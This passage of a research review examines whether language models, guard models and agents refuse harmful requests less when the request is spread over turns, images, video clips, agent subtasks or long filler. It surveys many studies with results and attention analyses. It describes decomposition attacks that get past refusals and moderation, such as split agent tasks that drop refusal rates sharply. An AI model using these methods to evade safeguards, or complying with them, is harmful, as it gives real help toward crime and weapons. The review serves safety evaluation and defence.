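| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The average of the six rows again falls fastest at the start, from 96% to 49% over the first five further answers, then to 31% over the next 45.

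The study has less independent data than its number of conversations suggests. Each tree contains only two first answers, so ten trees give 20 for each model and request. A model whose true rate of safe answers was 86% would still give 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. The 2,048 answers at depth 11 of a tree all follow from the same two first answers, so they are far from independent. More importantly, the study tested only two requests, so it can't show how common the decline is. Salmani and Lewis present their results as proof that it can happen. They relied on one judge, and note that an increasingly adversarial conversation may sway a judge that reads all of it.

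Their study measures persistence more than splitting. The first message already makes the harmful request and stays in the context throughout, so the model doesn't have to infer anything from separate pieces. In the robotics example, the builder would ask for the whole robot at once and then keep asking. Both persistence and splitting do create a growing record of the model's own replies.

### More turns can mean more attempts

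Repeated attempts can inflate success rates in conversations too. Suppose a model complies with probability 10% on each of eight independent tries. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

even though the model is exactly as likely to refuse the eighth time as the first. A study that counts a conversation as a failure when any answer is harmful would find a steep rise with length and no weakening behind it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found that the number of tries allowed and the choice of judge substantially change reported success rates.

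This objection does not explain the two declines above. Both studies report the share of unsafe answers at a given length, without adding in earlier failures. If each try were independent and had a 10% chance of an unsafe answer, they would have found 10% at every length. So the earlier conversation seems to affect the answer.

It need not wear the model down, though. Here is an invented example in which a conversation can be in one of two states. While its answers are safe, each new answer has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Once an answer has been unsafe, each new one has only a 5% chance of being safe again. The expected share of safe answers at the *n*th answer is

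*s*ₙ = 1/3 + (2/3) × 0.85ⁿ

which comes to 90% at the first answer and 58% at the sixth, and levels off at 33%. That is fairly close to the averages of 96%, 49% and 31% in the long conversations. In the example, neither probability changes as the conversation grows. All it takes to produce the curve is that one concession makes the next more likely.

The difference affects what a developer should fix. If length itself erodes caution, a conversation that has been safe for 40 answers is more likely to fail at the next answer than a new one. If concessions lead to more concessions, the long safe conversation is at no greater risk, and the developer should focus on preventing the first failure. A study could distinguish the two by taking only the conversations that have been safe so far and reporting how many fail at the next answer. Salmani and Lewis recommend something similar, measuring the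 time to the first unsafe answer and whether the model recovers afterwards.

### The simulated user changes too

The model's answers may become less safe partly because an automated user gets better at asking as the conversation goes on. Salmani and Lewis checked this by applying the same guard model to the user's messages. The share of safe messages generally rose, staying near or above 50% for much of the conversation after depths 30 to 40, while the model's answers kept getting less safe. More openly harmful messages therefore can't fully explain the decline. But they point out that a harmless-looking follow-up can still pursue the original goal. For example, a message that only asks the model to continue contains nothing a classifier would flag.

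The simulated user may also drift from its objective. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, saw this in trial runs of 30 turns with a user model trained specially for the role. After about 15 turns it gradually dropped its objective and began to thank the other model for its insights. Salmani and Lewis used ordinary safety-trained models as users, in conversations more than three times as long as that, so similar drift may explain why the messages became increasingly harmless. Such drift would normally make the tested model look safer, because the user has stopped pressing it. In their data the model looked less safe instead, which again suggests that its earlier answers contributed to the decline.

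The main experiment in *ADVERSA* found almost the opposite of their result. It had 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five harmful objectives and three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Four conversations ended in detailed harmful help, three in the first round and one in the second. In the other 11, the scores varied at first and then settled towards refusal.

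Part of that pattern comes from the experiment's design. A conversation stopped once the model gave in, so the later rounds include only models that had already resisted. The user model also declined three times to write its message, which left it with fewer attempts. But neither point explains why the 11 conversations that continued moved towards refusal, and Yang and colleagues' step-by-step dialogues also made models more cautious. Perhaps persistence makes stronger models more suspicious and weaker ones more accommodating, but fifteen conversations are far too few to establish that.

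### Does the decline level off?

Even if refusal weakens over a conversation, it might eventually level off. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a related problem, where models gradually drift from a harmless goal. In one task, a model had to keep a text formal and within set limits while the user made conflicting requests. In another, models played customers with fixed goals, such as changing a flight.

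At each turn *t*, Dongre and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. The divergence *D*ₜ is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and grows as they move apart. They describe its course as

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + noise − reminder

where *g* is the model's own tendency to move away from the goal or back towards it. If *g* pulls large divergences back down, *D* stops rising on average at some level *D*\*. To find that level, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

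*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ

When *b* is negative, the expected change is zero at *D*\* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated *D*\* was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the experimenters restated the goal at two points in the conversation.

A negative slope is fairly weak evidence of a pull back towards the goal, because a reading that is high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one anyway. The fact that divergence stayed within a narrow band is better evidence. But the rewriting task had only eight turns, and staying on a harmless task is different from refusing a harmful one.

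The refusal data only partly fit this picture. Unsafe answers in the dialogue benchmark barely rose between four turns and six, then rose another 4 points by eight. In the 101-message conversations, the decline slowed but continued near the end. A stable rate of safe answers can also still be low. For Gemma-4-26B on the medical request, only 15% of answers were still safe at the last depth.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

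An experimenter could measure the effect of delivering a request over several turns by giving a model the same user messages either one at a time or all in a single message, and scoring one final answer in each case. Only the turns and the model's replies between them would differ. Neither of the larger studies makes this comparison.

| As the conversation gets longer | Dialogues of up to 8 turns | Conversations of up to 51 answers |
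|---|---|---|
| Is the harmful goal the same? | yes | yes |
| Is the number of scored answers per length the same? | yes | yes |
| Is the total length the same? | no | no |
| Who wrote the earlier replies? | other models, with refusals removed | the tested model |
| Are techniques for getting around refusals added? | yes | no |
| Is the request explicit from the start? | usually not | yes |

The model's earlier replies are the hardest thing to control. Letting the tested model write them is realistic, but every conversation then develops differently, and a model that refuses early gets a different test from one that helps. A fixed script gives every model the same history, but it may include replies the tested model would never have produced. Running both versions would show how much the results depend on the script.

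Two other controls would help. An explicit request at the end of an equally long harmless conversation would show whether the length of a conversation by itself changes how often a model refuses. Jordan's results suggest that it can. Harmless requests split over the same number of turns would show whether a model that refuses more late in a conversation is responding to the harmful goal or just refusing more in general. The judge should see the final answer and the goal without the dialogue.

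### Newer models

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and the two models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so it is uncertain whether those models also refuse less when a harmful request is spread over a conversation.

Developers test their models over several turns, but the headline results compare a new model with an older one, so they can't show whether a model refuses less as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes better behaviour than Opus 5 in multi-turn tests on biological weapons, and worse behaviour on surveillance and influence operations. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than in recent Claude models, and multi-turn results about level with those of Mythos 5. Single-turn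 and multi-turn safety can evidently change separately, but a new model could match its predecessor on both and still refuse less at the eighth turn than at the first.

Some results bear on how models handle a goal that emerges gradually. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did, which matters because a late refusal comes after the model has given most of the help. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The closest of these results to a split request comes from OpenAI, which describes GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context and the user never asks outright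 for anything harmful.

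## Does the same happen with images, video clips and an agent's tools?

Models also refuse less often when a harmful request reaches them through images, videos or a series of agent subtasks. However, most of the image and video studies put the whole request into another medium without splitting it. The main agent study does split its tasks, but the agent never sees the pieces together.

### A harmful video with a harmless question

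In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on 5,020 harmful videos from three public collections. They paired each video with a harmful question or a harmless one on the same subject, and also asked both questions without the video. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal, or safe but not a refusal. The table averages the six models' rates.

| Input | Harmful answer | Refusal | Safe answer |
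|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 14% | 77% | 9% |
| Harmless question alone | 12% | 41% | 46% |
| Harmful video, harmful question | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Harmful video, harmless question | 48% | 14% | 37% |

With the video present, changing the question from harmful to harmless lowered the refusal rate by 39 percentage points but raised the rate of harmful answers by only 12, because safe answers replaced most of the lost refusals. One model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, gave harmful answers less often to the harmless questions (55%) than to the harmful ones (64%).

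Some of the refusals counted probably have nothing to do with safety. Without a video, the models refused 41% of the harmless questions, and Qwen2-VL-7B refused 91%. Many of these questions presumably refer to a video that isn't there, and the judge may have counted replies pointing this out as refusals.

The models mostly understood the videos. They gave the right label 81% to 96% of the time when asked about the setting, weapons, physical contact and the number of people. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether each model could identify the harmful intent in 300 of the videos, and 1,619 of the 1,800 answers (90%) at least partly matched a reference description. A model that can identify the intent when tested on it may still fail to do so while answering an ordinary question.

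In these inputs, the video conveys the harmful intent by itself and the question only adds a task, so the request is not split. The design is closer to Chu and colleagues' tests, in which models processed harmful passages as part of ordinary tasks, than to Fu and colleagues' benchmark.

The proposed fix is a prompt that tells the model to summarise the visual evidence and consider it together with the question before deciding whether to answer. In a test on half of the pairs of harmful videos and harmless questions, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, or to 0.1% when the prompt included eight worked examples. Without the examples, refusals rose from 14% to 81% on average, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly switched to safe answers instead. Every video in the test was harmful, so the results can't show whether the prompt improved the models' judgement or just made them refuse more.

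### The same request in words and in pictures

A model may refuse an image version of a request less often because the image is vaguer than the text. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this before comparing refusals. They took 972 harmful requests that exist both as text alone and as text with an image. GPT-5.4-mini judged the two versions to have the same intent in 97% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 98%.

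| Refusal of harmful requests | Text alone | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 47% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 42% | 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 4% |

The two models that judged the intent were also among the six tested. They identified the same intent in both versions when given them side by side, but they refused the image version over 20 percentage points less often than the other.

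In a second check, GPT-5.4-mini graded answers that the four open models gave when they didn't refuse an image version. Between 83% and 98% of these answers engaged with the harmful intent at least in part. Only a quarter of LLaVA-NeXT's answers addressed it fully, so a model that refused less often did not always give full harmful help. LLaVA-NeXT's percentages are all multiples of 6.25, which suggests this check covered only a small sample of its answers.

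Here the image typically supplies something that the text leaves out. In a harmless example, the text might ask how to assemble the object in the picture, and the picture would show a bookcase. This splits the request in two and also moves one part into another medium. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, and the number of pieces never varies.

*MMALIGNER* also offers an explanation and a fix. Using only text requests, the team found a refusal direction in the four open models. When they pushed the activations for harmless image inputs far enough along this direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of those inputs. Equally large pushes in two other directions produced refusals at most 18% of the time. So the mechanism that refuses harmful text still works when an image is present, but harmful image requests often fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 92% of the harmful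 text requests lay beyond the estimated point where refusal begins, compared with 43% of the image versions. The fix trains models to move harmful image requests past that point. It raised average refusal of these requests to 99% and reduced general performance by less than 2%.

### Does refusal depend mainly on the text?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 472 harmful intents. They varied the text and the image separately, using three kinds of text and eight image conditions. The table shows average refusal rates for some of these combinations.

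| What the text does | No image | Harmful picture | Harmful words shown as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the harmful request | 93% | 91% | 89% |
| Asks for the steps of the activity shown | not reported | 65% | 88% |
| Asks an unrelated, harmless question | 3% | 18% | 29% |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text. The top row supports this, since adding a harmful picture to an explicit request changed little. The bottom row is much weaker evidence, because a model is right to disregard the picture when it answers an unrelated harmless question. Any refusals in that row are over-refusal.

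The middle row is the most relevant to harm in images, because the text is neutral and all the harm is in the image. The models still refused most of these inputs, but less often when the image was a picture than when it showed harmful words. This may be partly because pictures are less specific than words. Refusal of harmful pictures ranged from 10% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93% for Qwen3.5-9B. The version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before answering refused only 51% of them, whereas extra reasoning made GPT-oss-120b safer on split text.

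These inputs move the whole goal from the text to an image instead of splitting it. In the models, Li and colleagues found an average of 88 neurons, less than 0.01% of the total, that contribute to refusing harmful text. Switching them off lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points, depending on the model. When they repeated the search with harmful images, they found at most nine neurons per model, and switching those off had no consistent effect.

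Attaching an image, even a blank one, can also change how often a model refuses. With a blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate for explicit harmful requests rose from 86% to 96%, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's fell from 79% to 72%. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) points out that earlier studies vary the request or the content of the image, but don't test the effect of attaching an image in itself. A study that compares text alone with text and an image should therefore include a blank image as a control.

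### Goals divided among several images

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, come closer to testing a split request. They turned 600 harmful questions into 2,676 cases with two to four images each and gave them to 19 models. Harmful compliance ranged from 15% for GPT-5.1 to 88% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Only some of the nine types of case divide the goal between pieces, while others keep a harmful item whole and change its surroundings.

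For 546 of the questions, they also compared a version with one image against a version with several.

| Harmful compliance | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama 3) | 27% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37% | 82% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 60% | 86% |

The average rises from 34% to 70%, but the comparison favours the cases with several images. Chen and colleagues tested each of those cases on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and revised any that failed to draw a harmful answer, for up to five rounds. They don't describe doing this for the single-image versions. The five models in the comparison also had the highest harmful compliance in their categories on the full set of cases, which again favours the cases with several images.

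The comparison also sets one image against a mixed group of two, three and four, so it can't show how refusal changes with each added image. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026), an attack paper, comes closest to showing this. It reports that undivided requests consistently failed, that three parts worked best of the three settings tested, and that more parts brought no gain. Three settings of one attack are too few to establish a trend.

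Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, studied sets of images that are harmful together even though each image is harmless alone. They measured whether models recognise the harm, and did not ask them to refuse. Their test had 287 harmful sets and 287 harmless ones.

| System | Harmful sets flagged | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 19% |
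| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6% | 1% |
| MiShield-8B, trained on such sets | 92% | 10% |

The three large general models could usually connect the images when asked to look for harm. This fits the long-input results, in which models could often piece together requests that they failed to refuse. The figures may overstate the three models' ability, because the same models helped to label the data. Claude Opus 4.6 also flagged a third of the harmless sets, so part of its high score comes from a general tendency to flag images.

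OpenAI's service received each set of images as a single merged picture. When Lv and colleagues merged the images for the three large models as well, the share of harmful sets those models flagged fell from 85% to 65% on average, perhaps because each image became smaller.

### Video clips

There appears to be no study of refusal that varies the number of video clips, so the claim that refusal weakens when a goal is spread over clips rests on indirect evidence. In *V-DEAL*, the harm is in one video. Zhu and colleagues included an image with each dialogue, but varied the number of turns.

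*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) shows that a video can be harmful when its individual frames are not. Human reviewers blocked 5.4% of single frames from one group of clips, hardly more than the 4.6% of control frames they blocked. Yet they blocked 87% of the complete clips that an automated judge had classified as harmful. When the frames were shuffled, they found only 11% of clips harmful, so much of the harm evidently depended on the order of the frames. The study concerns safety filters for generated video, so it is direct evidence about detection but only indirect evidence about refusal.

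A study of clips would also have to show that the model received frames from them, because many video models process only a few frames. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when four or eight frames were sampled, at most one came from an inserted clip, even if the clip took up 10% of the video.

Suppose a model samples eight evenly spaced frames from a one-minute video, or one every 7.5 seconds. A four-second clip at a random position has a 53% chance (4/7.5) of containing a sampled frame. If a harmful request is spread across four such clips at independent positions, the model receives frames from all four only 8% of the time (0.53⁴). Refusal could then fall steeply as the number of clips grows, even with no change in how the model evaluates the frames it receives.

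### Harmful tasks divided among an agent's steps

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. The tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with evidence. A language model divided each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of six.

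To check that the subtasks looked harmless, the team gave all 1,522 of them to three guard models without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks. The guards labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% as harmless. On a random sample of 150, one human annotator agreed with the three guards 95% to 99% of the time. But if each subtask has a 3% chance of looking suspicious, independently of the others, about 17% of tasks with six subtasks would contain at least one that does (1 − 0.97⁶). That is still much lower than in Fu and colleagues' benchmark, where 54% of the splits had a warning sign in at least one piece.

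The agents received either the whole task or one subtask at a time. Between subtasks, the experimenters cleared the conversation history, so only changes in the files, databases and other tools carried over. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks, and as completed if the final result passed every check.

| Agent | Refusal, whole task | Refusal, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
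|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Refusal rates fall very sharply when tasks are split. Even the highest rate on split tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's 17%, could come from the agent occasionally finding a single subtask suspicious. If an agent had a 3% chance of declining each of six subtasks, independently, it would decline at least one of them in about 17% of tasks.

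We can learn little from these results about whether an agent would recognise a harmful goal if it saw all the pieces. As in the many-session case, the agent sees only one harmless-looking subtask at a time, apart from traces of earlier subtasks left in its tools, so noticing the goal would take monitoring that links the subtasks. Kothamasu and colleagues deliberately cleared the agent's history to imitate someone using several accounts. A test in which the agent kept its history would be closer to the long-input and conversation studies.

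Splitting also makes the work easier, because the subtasks lay out a plan that the agent would otherwise have to devise. The clearest example is Qwen3-Coder-30B, which refused only 24% of whole tasks but completed just 16%. Its main obstacle was therefore ability, and its completion rate doubled when the tasks were split. Even with its refusals removed, a Llama 3.1 8B model completed none of the whole tasks.

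The newer and stronger agents completed fewer split tasks than smaller ones in the same model families, and refusal explains only part of the gap. Claude Opus 5 refused 26% of the split tasks it failed to complete, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 32%. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' records and attribute the lower completion rates to overthinking.

The study doesn't report how refusal changes with the number of subtasks. Completion showed no common trend across the agents as the number rose. The comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the number, because the tasks differ from group to group and the groups with three and nine subtasks contain only one task each.

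The size of the drop also depends on the tasks. On 365 tasks from an earlier benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, splitting lowered GPT-5-mini's refusal rate from 46% to 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 55% to 20%. Compared with these tasks, DecompBench's drew far more refusals when whole and fewer when split, probably because the whole tasks are more plainly harmful and the subtasks more neutral.

People have used this approach outside the laboratory. Kothamasu and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 report of an espionage campaign whose operators split their work into subtasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

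### When a harmless answer is not a refusal

Tool results can also bring harmful material into an agent's context. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models 296 openly harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help. The requests were not split across several inputs, and a model could refuse before or after opening the page. In English, the models opened the page for 47% of requests on average, and 56% of the answers they then gave were harmful.

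In languages other than English, the models opened more pages, but the four smallest then gave fewer harmful answers. The share of their answers that were harmful fell from 64% in English to 53% across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed at about 25% of answers, so these models had not become more cautious, but unusable answers rose from 8% to 22%. In a separate test, they could state the goal of 99% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% of the requests in the other four languages.

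Nawal and colleagues also used a language model to sort harmless answers by why they were harmless. When the four small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% of their harmless answers were real refusals. Another 51.5% cited the language as a problem or did not address the task. For the four closed models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, real refusals made up 77% to 91% of harmless answers, depending on the language. These exact shares are uncertain because they did not check the sorting against human labels.

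Safe answers in the image tests also don't always show that a model recognized the harm. Chen and colleagues used another model to classify the safe answers in their tests. It classified 87% of GPT-5.1's as refusals that correctly named the harm, compared with 13% of GPT-4o's and 2% of LLaVA-1.5's. LLaVA-1.5 complied with harmful requests least often of the open models, but in 47% of its safe answers it had misunderstood the request.

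## Is attention to the harmful material diluted?

At every position, a model's attention weights add up to 100%, so text added to an input takes attention away from what was already there. If a model refuses only when the harmful material gets enough attention, adding filler should eventually stop it from refusing. Guard models do fail roughly this way when a long harmless text contains one harmful passage. The explanation fits split requests less well, because models help with many of them even without filler.

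### How filler takes attention away

A model gives each earlier token *i* a score *s*ᵢ for its relevance to the current position. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where exp(*x*) means eˣ and the sum covers every token the model can read. Suppose an input has *k* harmful tokens that all score *s* + *g* and *N* filler tokens that all score *s*. The factor eˢ appears in every term and cancels, so the harmful tokens together get

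harmful share = *k*eᵍ / (*k*eᵍ + *N*)

With *k* = 50 harmful tokens and a score advantage of *g* = 4, each harmful token gets about 55 times as much attention as a filler token, but all 50 together still get only as much as 2,730 filler tokens.

| Filler tokens | Harmful share, *g* = 4 | Harmful share, *g* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 99.8% |
| 2,500 | 52% | 98% |
| 8,000 | 25% | 95% |
| 32,000 | 8% | 82% |

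By the formula, holding the share at half requires an advantage of *g* = ln(*N*/*k*), which is 1.6 with 250 filler tokens and 6.5 with 32,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and that an alternative to softmax avoids the problem by giving low-scoring tokens no weight.

Other repairs keep softmax and change the scores. Sharpening divides every score by a "temperature" below 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles *g*, which takes the share at 32,000 filler tokens from 8% back to 82%. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) found that adjusting the temperature to the input helps somewhat. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the scores by *c* × ln *N*, where *c* is a constant. This changes eᵍ in the formula to *N*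 raised to the power *cg*, so the share stops falling with length once *cg* reaches 1.

Real filler tokens don't all score the same, and a few high-scoring ones can dilute attention more than thousands of low-scoring ones. If 50 of the 250 filler tokens in the first row scored as high as the harmful ones, the harmful share would drop from 92% to 48% with no change in length.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured dilution by hiding one fact in a long text and asking small open models to recall it. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When the filler was made of similar statements, including some that contradicted the fact, its accuracy fell to 11–21%. Across five models, the attention left on the fact explained 35% to 58% of the variation in their performance, and length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B did almost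 as well as on short inputs until the fact's share of attention fell to about 35%, then quickly got worse. Recalling a fact is a different task from refusing a request, but the result suggests that the amount of filler may matter less than its content.

### A harmful passage in harmless text

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 13 guard models on inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They made each input by surrounding a safe or unsafe passage from one of 17 public test sets with Wikipedia text, after discarding any Wikipedia text that a panel of guards flagged.

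A guard's recall is the share of unsafe inputs that it flags. Two of the guards have both a strict and a loose setting, so there are 15 sets of results. Average recall across these fell by 50 points from the shortest inputs to the longest, while the share of safe inputs labelled safe fell by only 1 point. In a smaller test with six of the guards, recall also fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was conversation, code or Chinese text.

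The guards differed widely. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell from 84% to 69%, Llama Guard 3 from 66% to 15%, and WildGuard from 86% to almost zero. Dilution doesn't explain all of WildGuard's drop, because 40% of its outputs at the greatest length were unreadable and counted as errors.

As a control, Chen, Wu and Hu repeated the harmful passage until it filled the whole input, which lengthens the input without diluting the harm. The averages below are for the 13 guards at their strict settings.

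| Recall | 256 words | 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in filler | 76% | 25% | 51 points |
| Harmful passage repeated | 85% | 68% | 18 points |

Length alone therefore seems to account for about a third of the loss, and filler for the other 33 points. Some of those 33 points may come from the passage's position, which the softmax formula has no term for. Guards caught harmful passages at the start or end of an input more often than passages in the middle, and for user prompts the gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. The control repeats the passage at the start, middle and end, so it removes the effect of position along with the dilution.

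### Does lost attention cause the misses?

Models compute attention in many parallel units called heads, each with its own scores. In six of the guards, Chen, Wu and Hu measured how much attention the harmful passage received from the position where the guard gives its verdict, averaged over the heads. This average fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with a factor of about 12 over a similar range in the worked example with *g* = 4.

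They also measured the decision margin, which is the guard's score for the answer "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". A guard flags the input when the margin is above zero. When a harmful passage was placed in filler, the average margin shrank in all six guards as the input got longer. When the passage was repeated instead, attention to it did not fall and the margins showed no general decline. Attention, margin and recall tended to fall together even after adjusting for length, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.83.

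The researchers tested for a causal link by changing what the guards could attend to in inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words. Leaving only the harmful passage visible raised recall from 48% to 70%, while leaving only an equal amount of filler visible lowered it to 24%. Because the guards flagged about a quarter of inputs even with the passage hidden, their 25% recall at the greatest length may reflect very little real detection.

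The gain from hiding filler may understate the effect of dilution. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse on long inputs even when they can attend only to the relevant text, which would mean that length does harm without dilution. But Liu found that hiding neutral filler can itself reduce accuracy. At 32,000 tokens, hiding it lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler did no harm when left visible. Hidden tokens still take up positions, so they leave a long gap of a kind that was absent from the model's training.

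In a second intervention, Chen, Wu and Hu boosted attention to the harmful passage in the 5% of heads that were best at picking it out. An eightfold boost raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same boost in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This is the most direct evidence that attention affects the verdict, but the gain is modest. The boost was larger than the average loss of attention, yet it restored far less recall than hiding the filler did. Other heads and processing before the verdict presumably also matter.

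### Two repairs for guard models

Chunked detection divides the input into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each, and flags the whole input if any segment is flagged. Head sharpening lowers the temperature in the attention heads that best pick out harmful passages. Chen, Wu and Hu chose the settings for each guard according to the input's length and whether it was a prompt or an answer. They then tested both methods on held-out data and on four other sets of long inputs.

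The table shows F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe). Two of the five tests contain only unsafe inputs, so the table shows recall for those instead.

| Average of six guards | Unmodified | Chunked detection | Head sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the main test | 65 | 82 | 76 |
| Average score on five tests | 62 | 84 | 74 |
| Safe inputs wrongly flagged, main test | 17% | 29% | 22% |
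| Text processed at 32,768 words, compared with one ordinary check | 1 × | 2.9 × | 1.8 × |

Across the five tests, chunking gained 22 points and sharpening gained 13. Chunking improved two NemotronGuard models by 40 points each but did not help PolyGuard, which was already fairly good on long inputs. Three of the 22 points came from YuFeng-XGuard's result on a test of prompts containing many harmful examples, where its recall rose from 11% to 100%. But 88% of its original outputs on that test had been unreadable, so chunking mainly fixed a formatting failure.

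False alarms increase with the number of chunks because one mistaken flag is enough to flag the whole input. With 512-word chunks, guards wrongly flagged 14% of safe 256-word inputs and 35% of safe 32,768-word inputs, which are split into 64 chunks. If the chunks' errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.4% per added chunk would produce that rise. With 64-word chunks, the longest inputs are split into 512 chunks, and the guards flagged 75% of the safe ones.

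Sharpening recovered less than one might expect from the softmax formula. At 32,768 words, the best single setting, which used a temperature of 0.5, raised the average score from 40 to 56. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 in the same share of heads raised it only to 49. The best chunk size raised it to 78, close to the 83 for short inputs. Sharpening increases attention to the tokens that already have the highest attention scores, which may not be the harmful ones.

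The same doubt applies to a test on four chat models. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, sharpened the models' attention and cut harmful compliance from 100% to 51% on average, with only a small loss of quality on harmless tasks. The starting figure is 100% because they used only prompts that had already worked. Attack methods had tuned many of those prompts to the unmodified models, so almost any change to the models might have stopped some of them. Hu and colleagues also suggest that sharpening may sometimes fix attention on the text around a request, so that the model misses the request itself. Harmful compliance would then fall even though the model had not recognised any harm.

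### Harmful sentences in a growing list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested dilution with many short harmful sentences instead of one passage. They gave three small chat models numbered lists of up to 200 sentences and asked which ones were hateful, offensive or toxic. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, recall and precision fell.

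The fall in precision is weak evidence of dilution. Suppose a list contains 10 harmful sentences, and a model always finds 9 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Its precision is 90% (9/10) if the list has 10 harmless sentences and 32% (9/28) if it has 190, although the model is just as good at judging each sentence.

The fall in recall is better evidence, because adding harmless sentences doesn't automatically lower recall. But the models had to report sentence numbers, and they were better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at identifying which ones, so some may have detected the harm but given the wrong numbers.

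Harmless images and sounds can have a similar effect. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested guards on requests for video with sound in which one part, such as the text or an image, was harmful. As the number of harmless parts rose from one to three, recall fell from 79% to 60% for one guard and from 73% to 56% for another. Recall for a third, PerceptGuard, rose from 76% to 89% and then fell to 79%, so adding harmless parts doesn't always lower recall.

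### Split requests fail without any filler

All of these tests use passages or sentences that are harmful by themselves, whereas the harm in a split request comes from combining the pieces. Splitting one 50-token passage into two 25-token pieces leaves *k* unchanged in the formula, so the pieces' total share of attention stays the same as long as their scores don't change.

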